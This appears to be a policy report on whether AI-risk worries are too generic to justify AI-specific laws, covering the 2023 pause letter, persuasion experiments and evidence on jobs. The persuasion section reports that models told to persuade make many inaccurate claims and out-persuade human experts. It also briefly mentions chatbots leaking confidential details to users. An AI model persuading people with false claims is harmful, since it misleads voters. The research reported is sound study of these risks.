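# Are concerns about AI risk too vague and generic to justify rules aimed at AI?

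## The 2023 pause letter and the objection that its worries fit any technology

People who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often give reasons that earlier generations gave for fearing other inventions. They expect AI to spread propaganda, take away jobs, or let unelected company leaders make large decisions. Critics reply that such worries are too vague and general to justify restricting AI in particular, since printing, broadcasting and the Internet raised them too. The dispute matters to lawmakers, who can write laws about AI or laws about the harms that apply to whatever tool a person uses.

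A generic worry is one that people could state in the same words about many technologies. An AI-specific risk exists, or is clearly larger, because of an identifiable feature of AI systems. Much of the disagreement is about which worries are generic and which are AI-specific, and it goes back to an open letter of March 2023.

### What the letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier the same month. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. The proposed pause would have let companies keep selling and using systems they had already trained.

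The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked policymakers for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups,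 and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter gives much less space to its reasons for the pause and presents most of them as four rhetorical questions. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth; automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones; develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace them; or risk losing control of civilization. They added that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." They wanted developers to build powerful AI only once there was well-founded confidence that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

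The letter contains no explanation of how a system somewhat larger than GPT-4 would bring about any of these outcomes. A footnote cites a dozen books and papers, ranging from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of language models. One sentence, however, describes laboratories racing to build AI systems that nobody, including their creators, can understand, predict or reliably control, a concern that could hardly apply to radio.

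### Aaronson's questions to the signatories

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, gave the objection its sharpest early form. He was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, and said that he answered only for himself. He did not find extreme caution absurd. He allowed that advanced AI might one day need safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, and that a single major tragedy caused by a generative model might bring him round to a pause. Before that, he had four questions:

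1. Would the reasons for the pause have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, airplanes or the Internet?
2. Why six months, rather than six weeks or six years?
3. What would ever show that it was safe to resume, and why would the same caution not apply forever?
4. How could people who had until lately ridiculed GPT as unimpressive now declare it an existential danger?

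Aaronson pressed the printing-press question hardest. He thought a signatory whose reasons were all generic should be willing to say that Europe ought to have paused improving printing presses to avert its religious wars, and paused scaling radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler. That signatory should also believe that governments would have foreseen those harms and managed the pauses well. Aaronson said he would be less confused if people openly argued this.

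Aaronson knew of one view whose holders could answer him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued in *TIME* that the letter did not go nearly far enough. He wanted all scaling of AI stopped until researchers solved the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), with military strikes on data centres if necessary. On Aaronson's account, people who hold this view can say that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans. They can say that a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing, and that scaling may resume when researchers understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems will do nothing bad. They can also say that GPT-4 is frightening because it is extremely impressive.

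Aaronson called Yudkowsky's position consistent, so the comparison with the printing press does not count against it, but he still did not accept it. He thought the causal story from a GPT-5 training run to the death of everyone on Earth had too many gaps, and that he could just as easily complete a story in which GPT-5 saves the world from various human stupidities.

Several readers discussed the printing-press question in the comments under Aaronson's post. One, Damian, would not have paused radio as it was, but would have paused a radio that picked up distant signals with ten vacuum tubes, the thoughts of mammals with a hundred, and something incomprehensible in space with a thousand, while its builders admitted each month that they did not know why. His reasons were that AI was improving at a nonlinear rate, that there was no obvious obstacle to much better performance, and that its makers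 did not understand it and apparently could not control it even then. Another reader, Christopher, wrote that if the first printing press or airplane did not work, the inventor could repair it, but a mistake in aligning a system capable of destroying its makers might leave nobody to repair anything. The only precedent he could think of was the fear that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, a question physicists settled by calculation beforehand.

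Unlike the letter's rhetorical questions, these replies name specific features. We can check whether radio had them, and it mostly did not. Whether AI has them is a separate question, and Christopher's argument in particular assumes a level of capability that GPT-4 plainly lacked. But two of Damian's grounds, poor understanding and poor control, were already in the letter's sentence about systems that their creators cannot predict. So the printing-press question is a much stronger objection to the lines about propaganda and jobs than to that sentence.

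A third reader, Alexis Hunt, accepted that the reasoning applied to any technology and saw nothing wrong with that. Hunt thought that if a new tool lets people do terrible things, society should make sure they don't. Hunt would even have supported a pause of about eighteen months so that lawmakers could prepare for the harms they could already foresee. But Hunt denied that scaling, the training of ever larger models, was a coherent thing to regulate. Hunt gave the example of an engineer who lets an AI model check the plans for a building that then collapses. Hunt blamed the engineer for neglecting a legal duty to verify the plans, and would aim the law at that neglect.

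The Future of Life Institute had historical examples of its own. A footnote to the letter gives examples of things society has paused before: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. In its replies to critics, the institute added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA prohibited some of them and designed rules for resuming others. Most of these are things that societies did stop or restrict, whereas Aaronson listed inventions that nobody paused and that most people are now glad to have. Either list can look decisive on its own. Governments did not pause radio or airplanes, but they do license radio stations and certify aircraft. Aaronson's examples are therefore evidence against a pause but very weak evidence against regulation in general, and he did not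 claim that they counted against it.

The other three questions drew weaker answers. Aaronson reported a colleague's explanation for the six months, which was that researchers' safety papers kept going out of date with each new model, and joked that half a year was just enough to get papers into conferences. The institute conceded that its wider proposals would take longer than six months and hoped that the pause would give companies time to coordinate. Damian proposed resuming once researchers could tell whether going further created an immediate danger, which is at least a condition that someone could meet. A reader answered the charge of ridiculing GPT while fearing it by passing on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply that the danger comes from real ability combined with unreliability, as with an unreliable airplane approved for mass travel. Aaronson found this strained, because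 the feared outcomes he could think of, such as election-swaying propaganda or a designed virus, would all take impressive ability. His doubt is fair for those outcomes but less so for a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, where the unreliability causes the harm.

### Different worries, one remedy

Other critics focused less on the printing press and more on how the letter combined its worries. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separated the worries about contaminated information and lost jobs from those about the loss of human control or of all human life. He took both groups seriously but thought they required very different approaches. He was also confident that the institute had combined them on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available move that would lay the groundwork for responding to either.

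He thought the combination was a problem because requiring developers to first show confidence that a system's effects will be positive comes close to a ban. No new technology with wide effects on society could meet that burden. He would have required certainty that a new system can be contained and poses no existential risk before anyone develops it, and a public risk assessment before anyone deploys it. That wording ties each demand to a stated danger. He still welcomed the letter, mainly because a short pause would show that laboratories can coordinate at all. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a narrower open letter. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they requested the means to coordinate later and did not ask for a change to the present pace.

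There is a political case for combining different worries. In the comments on *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn argued that a moratorium needs the support of a global majority, who need not share his fear of human extinction. Tristan Williams, who broadly favoured the letter, doubted in the same discussion that the letter's question about propaganda had much to do with extinction. Two months later, a much shorter statement focused on a single worry. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed one sentence that named extinction and asked for no particular measure.

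Colbourn's description of a mixed coalition seems to fit the people who signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper that was not peer-reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed or surveyed 37 early signatories. Many were not mainly concerned with existential risk, and many neither expected nor advocated a pause. But all agreed that it was dangerous to release advanced models rapidly, with minimal testing, when experts could not fully understand how the models behave.

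That shared concern is about releasing models, but the letter asked for a pause in training them. A model that is never released cannot flood information channels. A commenter in another online discussion of the letter noted that most of its rhetorical questions concern how people deploy AI, not how they develop it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who commented on Aaronson's post, thought it more sensible to restrict the deployment of current models first. He argued that these models could already be causing harm, that outsiders could verify such a restriction more easily, and that companies would have less reason to train new models if they could not sell them. Mowshowitz thought it more practical to restrict training. Training a very large model is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, so a government can find it and stop it, whereas almost anyone can build on a model that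 already exists.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were among the main risks of AI, but argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the letter described each one wrongly. They were more concerned about people trusting careless output than about a flood of deliberate propaganda, which they thought unlikely because propaganda is harder to distribute than to write. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. On labour, they described a shift of power from workers to companies, such as those that trained image generators on artists' work without credit or payment, rather than the end of all jobs. On safety, they pointed to security flaws instead of lost control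 over civilization. Users had already got confidential details out of almost every released chatbot, and an attacker might do worse with an assistant connected to someone's e-mail.

A pause on new training would not fix any of the three problems, because existing products cause them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a technology so cheap and widely understood could be contained, since a compressed version of one of Meta's models already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law because the harms and suitable interventions differ between applications, such as a search engine and a medical tool.

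The letter cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, but the researchers who wrote that paper also objected. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, they called for rules that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products put out. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, but said that academics should not either, and that the workers, migrants and artists whom AI affects should have a say. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute that published the letter answered that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. A regulator could measure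 this, but the answer does not connect the threshold with propaganda, jobs or any other named harm.

### Three charges inside "vague and generic"

The phrase "vague and generic" covers three charges: that nobody has stated the steps to the harm, that the worry fits other technologies equally well, and that the proposed remedy does not follow from the worry, even if the worry is sound. Critics of the letter often made all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but a single worry may be subject to one charge and not the others.

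Whether a worry is generic is a separate question from whether it is vague. A government could pay writers to invent false stories and post them from fake accounts. The steps in that scheme are clear, but the worry is generic because the scheme doesn't need AI. The fear that nonhuman minds will replace humanity does not apply to the printing press, but the letter gives no steps leading to that outcome. The leaking chatbots that Narayanan and Kapoor described involve clear steps and a feature of language models, but halting the training of new models would not fix them. A critic who objects that steps are missing wants a threat model, which is an account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and with what resources. A defender who replies only that AI is unprecedented has not answered that objection.

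The objection that a worry fits any technology is the easiest to overrate, because it has no bearing on how large the risk is. Cars and aircraft can both kill passengers and bystanders when a part fails or the operator makes a mistake. This overlap is no evidence that crashes are rare or harmless, and governments regulate both machines. Similarly, the fact that radio carried propaganda doesn't show how many people AI propaganda will mislead.

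The overlap does matter to the choice of remedy. Drivers need licences and obey speed limits, while aircraft need certified designs and air traffic control, because the shared danger of a crash arises from different features and different precautions reduce it. If a harm has many sources, a restriction on AI also leaves the others open to people who intend the harm. And a person who would pause AI for a reason that applied just as well to radio has to accept a pause on radio too, or find a relevant difference. The difference can be one of degree, since perhaps AI does the same damage faster or at a thousandth of the cost, but the argument then depends entirely on that claim about speed or cost, which needs evidence.

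A rule aimed at AI can still be justified when the worry behind it also applies to other technologies. Lawmakers sometimes regulate where it is easiest to do so, and the Future of Life Institute stressed that very few companies could train models larger than GPT-4. That is a respectable reason to regulate those companies, provided the rule would reduce the harm and not merely inconvenience them.

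### Measuring what AI adds, and choosing a rule

To say that AI makes something worse is to compare it with a situation in which AI is absent or less capable. That situation is the baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its sources. Marginal risk is the part that a model or a technology adds to the baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the technology − risk in the baseline

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a certain fraud succeeds against 20 in every 1,000 people when the criminal has e-mail and a search engine, and against 23 when he also has a language model. The absolute risk is 23 in 1,000 and the marginal risk of the model is 3 in 1,000. If the baseline is instead a world without the Internet, where the fraud succeeds against 2 in 1,000, the same model's marginal risk rises to 21 in 1,000, because the comparison now counts the Internet's share of the harm as AI's. Two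 people who agree on the facts can therefore give very different figures for "the risk of AI". A low marginal risk can still matter, since 3 in 1,000 means 3,000 extra victims in a population of a million. Where the absolute risk is high but AI adds little, the case for acting against fraud is still strong, though the case for acting against the model is weak. Researchers have since developed a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk, which this report discusses later with the case of biological weapons.

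Laws, too, can be technology-neutral or technology-specific. A technology-neutral law applies whatever tool a person uses; bills in the United States call this generally applicable law. Under Hunt's proposal, for example, the government would enforce high standards of fairness for every hiring process, and companies that sell AI hiring tools would have to make their products meet them. A technology-specific law creates duties that apply only to a named technology, such as a duty to watermark AI-generated images.

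A law that names a technology can still be narrow. A blanket measure covers a whole technology whatever its use or danger, while a targeted measure covers only the use, capability, actor or system that a stated harm comes from. The watermarking duty names AI but is targeted. The institute called its pause specific because it applied to so few companies. By these definitions, however, the pause was a blanket measure, since it would have stopped every training run above a certain size, whether the resulting model was meant to predict protein structures or write propaganda.

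This report next applies four questions to each of these cases: propaganda, jobs, corporate power, biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, the later calls for a slowdown, and two groups of laws. The questions are the report's own, though they draw partly on Aaronson and the letter's critics.

1. What harm do people claim, and by what steps would it happen?
2. What does AI add to it, compared with a stated baseline?
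3. Which feature of AI adds it?
4. Does the proposed measure act on that feature?

The consequences of an unfavourable answer depend on which question it answers. If nobody can describe the steps, the claim needs to be developed further before anyone can assess it. If AI adds little, the harm may still be grave, but a technology-neutral law is the natural way to address it. If AI adds a great deal but the measure does not address the feature responsible, the risk remains as large as before and lawmakers need a different measure.

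## Propaganda: whether AI persuades better than people do

Governments and political campaigns spread falsehoods through print, radio and social media long before language models existed. The worry about machines flooding information channels, as the pause letter states it, is generic because it includes no feature that sets AI apart. Four claims would make it specific to AI: that AI cuts the cost of a message almost to nothing, that it can tailor a message to a single reader, that it can hold a live conversation with that reader, and that it argues more persuasively than human experts.

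Even if all four are true, propaganda does harm only if somebody produces a message, gets people to pay attention to it and changes their minds, and the change lasts until they vote or otherwise act on it. Low cost makes messages easier to produce, but skill at persuasion helps only once people are paying attention.

### Cheap messages, tailored messages and conversations

The claim about cost holds up well for production. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a paper on personalised persuasion by language models, roughly estimates that engaging a US town of up to 50,000 people in debate would cost about $50, with the large assumption that a campaign could approach all of them online. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a real operation that used AI to publish more articles on more topics. Readers found them as persuasive and credible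 as the earlier articles that people had put together.

Tailoring seems to matter much less. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, lists three studies of how targeted AI messages affect people's attitudes, none of which found a significant advantage over untargeted ones. In a much larger test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and the researchers trained others on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points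 on average and never more than one point.

Conversation made a larger difference. A chat with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and a chat with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. But people can hold conversations too, so conversation is an AI-specific risk only if a model does it better than people do, or does it where no person would.

### Why the comparison group should be human

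The 2025 experiments could not show whether AI models persuade better than people do, because the control group had no persuasive conversation. The difference between the two groups is the whole effect of hearing a case argued, including whatever a competent person would have achieved with the same case. To find what AI adds, researchers have to compare conversations with a model to conversations with a human persuader.

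If a model moves opinion by 12.9 points and a champion debater moves it by 8.3, AI adds 4.6 points for a campaign that would otherwise have used the debater. For a campaign that would otherwise have sent nobody, AI adds all 12.9 points.

An early comparison with human persuasion found no advantage for AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved it by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects had fallen to 0.206 and 0.196. In a second experiment, a newer model did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

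### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down machine

A year later, researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute compared AI models with live human persuaders in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals and were then randomly assigned to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes.

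The human persuaders came from three groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The second group were the top performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. The third group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

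| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect over control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The margin of error puts the AI's lead over the debaters between 3.1 and 6.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, comparing each group with the AI in its own experiment. The debaters themselves improved by one point, which could have been luck.

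Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed did eliminate its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its checkable factual claims also fell under the limits, from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very closely. AI's advantage therefore appears to come from the amount of information it can deliver in a short time. That may also explain Chen and colleagues' result, since their chatbot, which was told to listen, build rapport and use simple language, wrote a median of only 258 words in a whole conversation.

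The study's design may have exaggerated people's disadvantage in speed. To keep AI-written text out of the human replies, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. A campaign office that could paste in prepared paragraphs would be faster, though probably still slower than a model.

The fourth experiment measured real donations, though only of small sums. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

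Most of the effect on opinions then wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The effect probably fades gradually, because in the 2025 experiments 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign that talked to people in the week before a vote would therefore keep more of its gains than one that talked to them months earlier.

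### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This matters because an advantage that comes from information might be harmless, or even welcome, if the information were true. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using a language model, whose ratings they tested against those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The most effective of eight prompts was an instruction to rely on facts and evidence, which raised persuasion by 27% over a plain instruction to be persuasive. With that prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

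The errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the models persuade. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not persuade better. This is only mildly reassuring, because listeners did not penalise falsehood. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up.

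### Getting people to listen

The participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Critics of the propaganda worry think the hard part is getting people to read propaganda at all, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their reply to the pause letter. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) gave the fullest early version of this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They pointed out that the Internet already holds far more misinformation than people read, and that the average user sees very little of it. Most of its audience is a small group of active users who go looking for it, often strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions. In their view, even if AI made false stories much easier to write, the extra stories would compete for the same limited attention, and most people would never see the better-made ones.

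After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI had not had the outsized effects people predicted. They also drew on older research into political advertising, including a field experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI spreads, most people will still consume little political news and durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale.

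The 2026 experiments overturn one part of this case. Simon and Altay wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, which was a fair reading in 2025 but no longer is for text conversations. The argument about reach still holds, and Hackenburg and colleagues count reach among the barriers to real-world influence. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation (an invented figure), average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first and by about 0.02 points ten months later.

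The argument about supply, however, concerned posts and articles. False posts were already abundant in 2023, but patient, well-informed, one-to-one argument was scarce because it took a trained person's time. The canvassers in the experiments cost £140 an hour. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers answer some of the replies, while a model could answer all of them. Without AI, those voters would often have no conversation at all, so the larger figure, the effect over control, is closer to what AI adds. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale, but set this aside as entirely speculative. That is less speculative now that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

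Nobody has yet shown that enough voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot for ten minutes without being paid. Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of attracting them, and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They also found ordinary methods much easier to expand. Their estimate is based on models that persuaded no better than an advertisement, so the cost may be lower with newer models.

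### Which rules would reduce the harm

A rule requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI would be technology-specific and easy to write, but it would do little to make their messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed people policy messages that were labeled as AI-written, labeled as human-written or unlabeled. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their views, how accurate they judged the message to be or whether they intended to share it. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

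Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human. But people's ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. Disclosure can still be worthwhile for honesty's sake, and it might lead some people to refuse to talk to the AI, an effect that experiments on paid participants cannot easily detect.

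A halt to training larger models would be less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computation would make it 1.59 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By the paper's figures, training Llama-3.1-8B took about a twenty-eighth of the computation used for GPT-4, so the pause letter's proposed limit would never have applied to it. However, the model that picked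 the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which a lasting halt in 2023 would have prevented. The models that beat the debaters already exist, and a halt today would leave them in use.

The remaining option is technology-neutral rules on fraud and political advertising. In *The AI Election Panic*, Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argued against outright bans on political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, because AI content had had limited impact on recent elections and such bans could restrict free expression. In the best-known American case, which Calvet-Bademunt recounts, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The case hardly needed a new category of offence, because a law against impersonating a candidate to keep people from the polls would cover such calls whether the voice came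 from AI or a human impressionist. Rules on who may pay for political messages, and whether the payer must be named, apply when propagandists try to reach an audience, which is the most difficult stage of their work.

None of the experiments tested such laws, so the argument for them depends on where they would act. Even so, the evidence favours them over both a disclosure rule and a halt. Their gap is that journalists and rival campaigns can see and answer an advertisement, but cannot see a million private conversations, each worded differently. Lawmakers could require anyone who pays for political persuasion to keep a record of the conversations and be liable for false statements of fact in them, whether a volunteer or a model wrote them. If they wanted a rule for AI alone, they could limit the length and pace of a campaign chatbot's replies, an idea drawn from the slowed-down AI in the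 2026 experiments. This would restrict the feature that gives AI its advantage, but it would also slow a chatbot whose facts are correct. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, which lists harmful manipulation among its risks, instead places duties on the companies that develop them.

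## Job losses: separating AI from earlier automation

Machines put people out of work long before language models existed. Hand weavers' wages fell sharply and many thousands lost their trade after mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century, as Tawil recounts in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026). The pause letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs, and hand weavers could have asked much the same question about looms.

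In *Robots and Jobs*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones (areas within which people live and work) whose industries adopted many industrial robots with zones whose industries adopted few. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. According to MIT News, each robot replaced about 3.3 workers nationally between 1990 and 2007. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs lost.

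The worry about job losses is generic, but it was correct about robots. A critic can fairly say that governments did not halt robotics over those 400,000 jobs, and that workers displaced by AI should get the same help as workers displaced by any other machine. To answer this, a defender of rules for AI needs a reason to expect that people who lose jobs to AI will have more trouble finding new work than people who lost jobs to robots.

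### Whether displaced workers will have somewhere to go

In the past, automation usually created work as well as destroying it. A machine made a product cheaper, so people bought more of it or spent the savings on something else, and employers needed staff for tasks that the machine could not do. Many of those tasks were new. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

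This pattern depends on machines being narrow. A welding robot cannot also do the accounts or answer customers. Some economists think AI might replace human labour in most tasks at once, including newly created ones. If a company invented a new kind of service and an AI system could learn to provide it as quickly as a person could, displaced workers would gain no work from it. That generality would make the risk specific to AI.

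Anton Korinek is the best-known economist to take this possibility seriously. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how work and wages would change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at a human level. It treats work as a set of tasks that differ in how much computation they require, and assumes that machines can handle more complex tasks each year. If human tasks can be endlessly complex, some work always remains for people, and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain has finite computing capacity, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse.

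Even before that point, wages could rise or fall. Automation lowers them, while investment in equipment that makes the remaining human tasks more productive raises them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between these two effects, and its baseline scenario reaches full automation within 20 years. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thinks new jobs probably won't fully make up for the losses.

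Other economists expect AI to affect jobs more as earlier automation did. Tawil places Daron Acemoglu, who produced the robot estimate with Pascual Restrepo, alongside Narayanan and Kapoor among those who think AI will displace and assist workers gradually, over several decades. They expect unreliable output and the difficulty of reorganising companies to slow adoption. The labour economist David Autor thinks AI could create more opportunities for workers than it removes, but he does not treat this as the default outcome. Restrepo accepts the premise of AGI and still concludes that most human work will survive. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks most of what people do is not important enough to automate.

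People also disagree about what happens to a job when AI takes over most of it. Amodei has suggested that people could become more productive at whatever remains. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that lawyers who have 90% of their work automated might have less to do, so firms would need fewer of them. But the remaining tasks can also expand, or the job can gain new ones, until it becomes a different job. We therefore can't work out how many people will lose their jobs by counting the tasks that AI can do.

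AI can already do a much wider range of work than a robot can. Tawil describes an OpenAI test made up of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, which took people an average of seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. Unlike much office work, these tasks came with clear instructions and ended in a product that someone could grade. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can do many kinds of work, but weaker evidence that it can fill whole jobs.

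*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that lets readers set the disputed number, which is how many new human tasks appear for each task that AI automates. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The paper, published by an institute that belongs to Anthropic, gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

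Even in that scenario, displaced workers could still do physical work, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Wages outside cognitive occupations end up 34% higher than they would be without AI. The unemployment arises because workers cannot easily change occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician. This resembles earlier automation, but is much larger and faster. The claim that AI will leave people no work at all is true only if robots also become capable of physical work, or if demand for physical and personal services is too small to employ everyone.

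### What the 19% gap measures

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how easily language models could automate an occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

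The 19% figure measures a gap between employment in exposed jobs and in less exposed ones, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. Firms then hire fewer junior programmers, and 100 people who would have become programmers work in hospitals instead. Exposed jobs now employ 900 and the others 1,100, a gap of 18%, but 2,000 people are still employed. In the real data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. Total employment fell by 1.9% at ages 22 to 25 and grew in every older age group.

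Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy. Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but the records do not show that they dismissed more of them. This matters for policy because most help for displaced workers goes to people who have lost a job.

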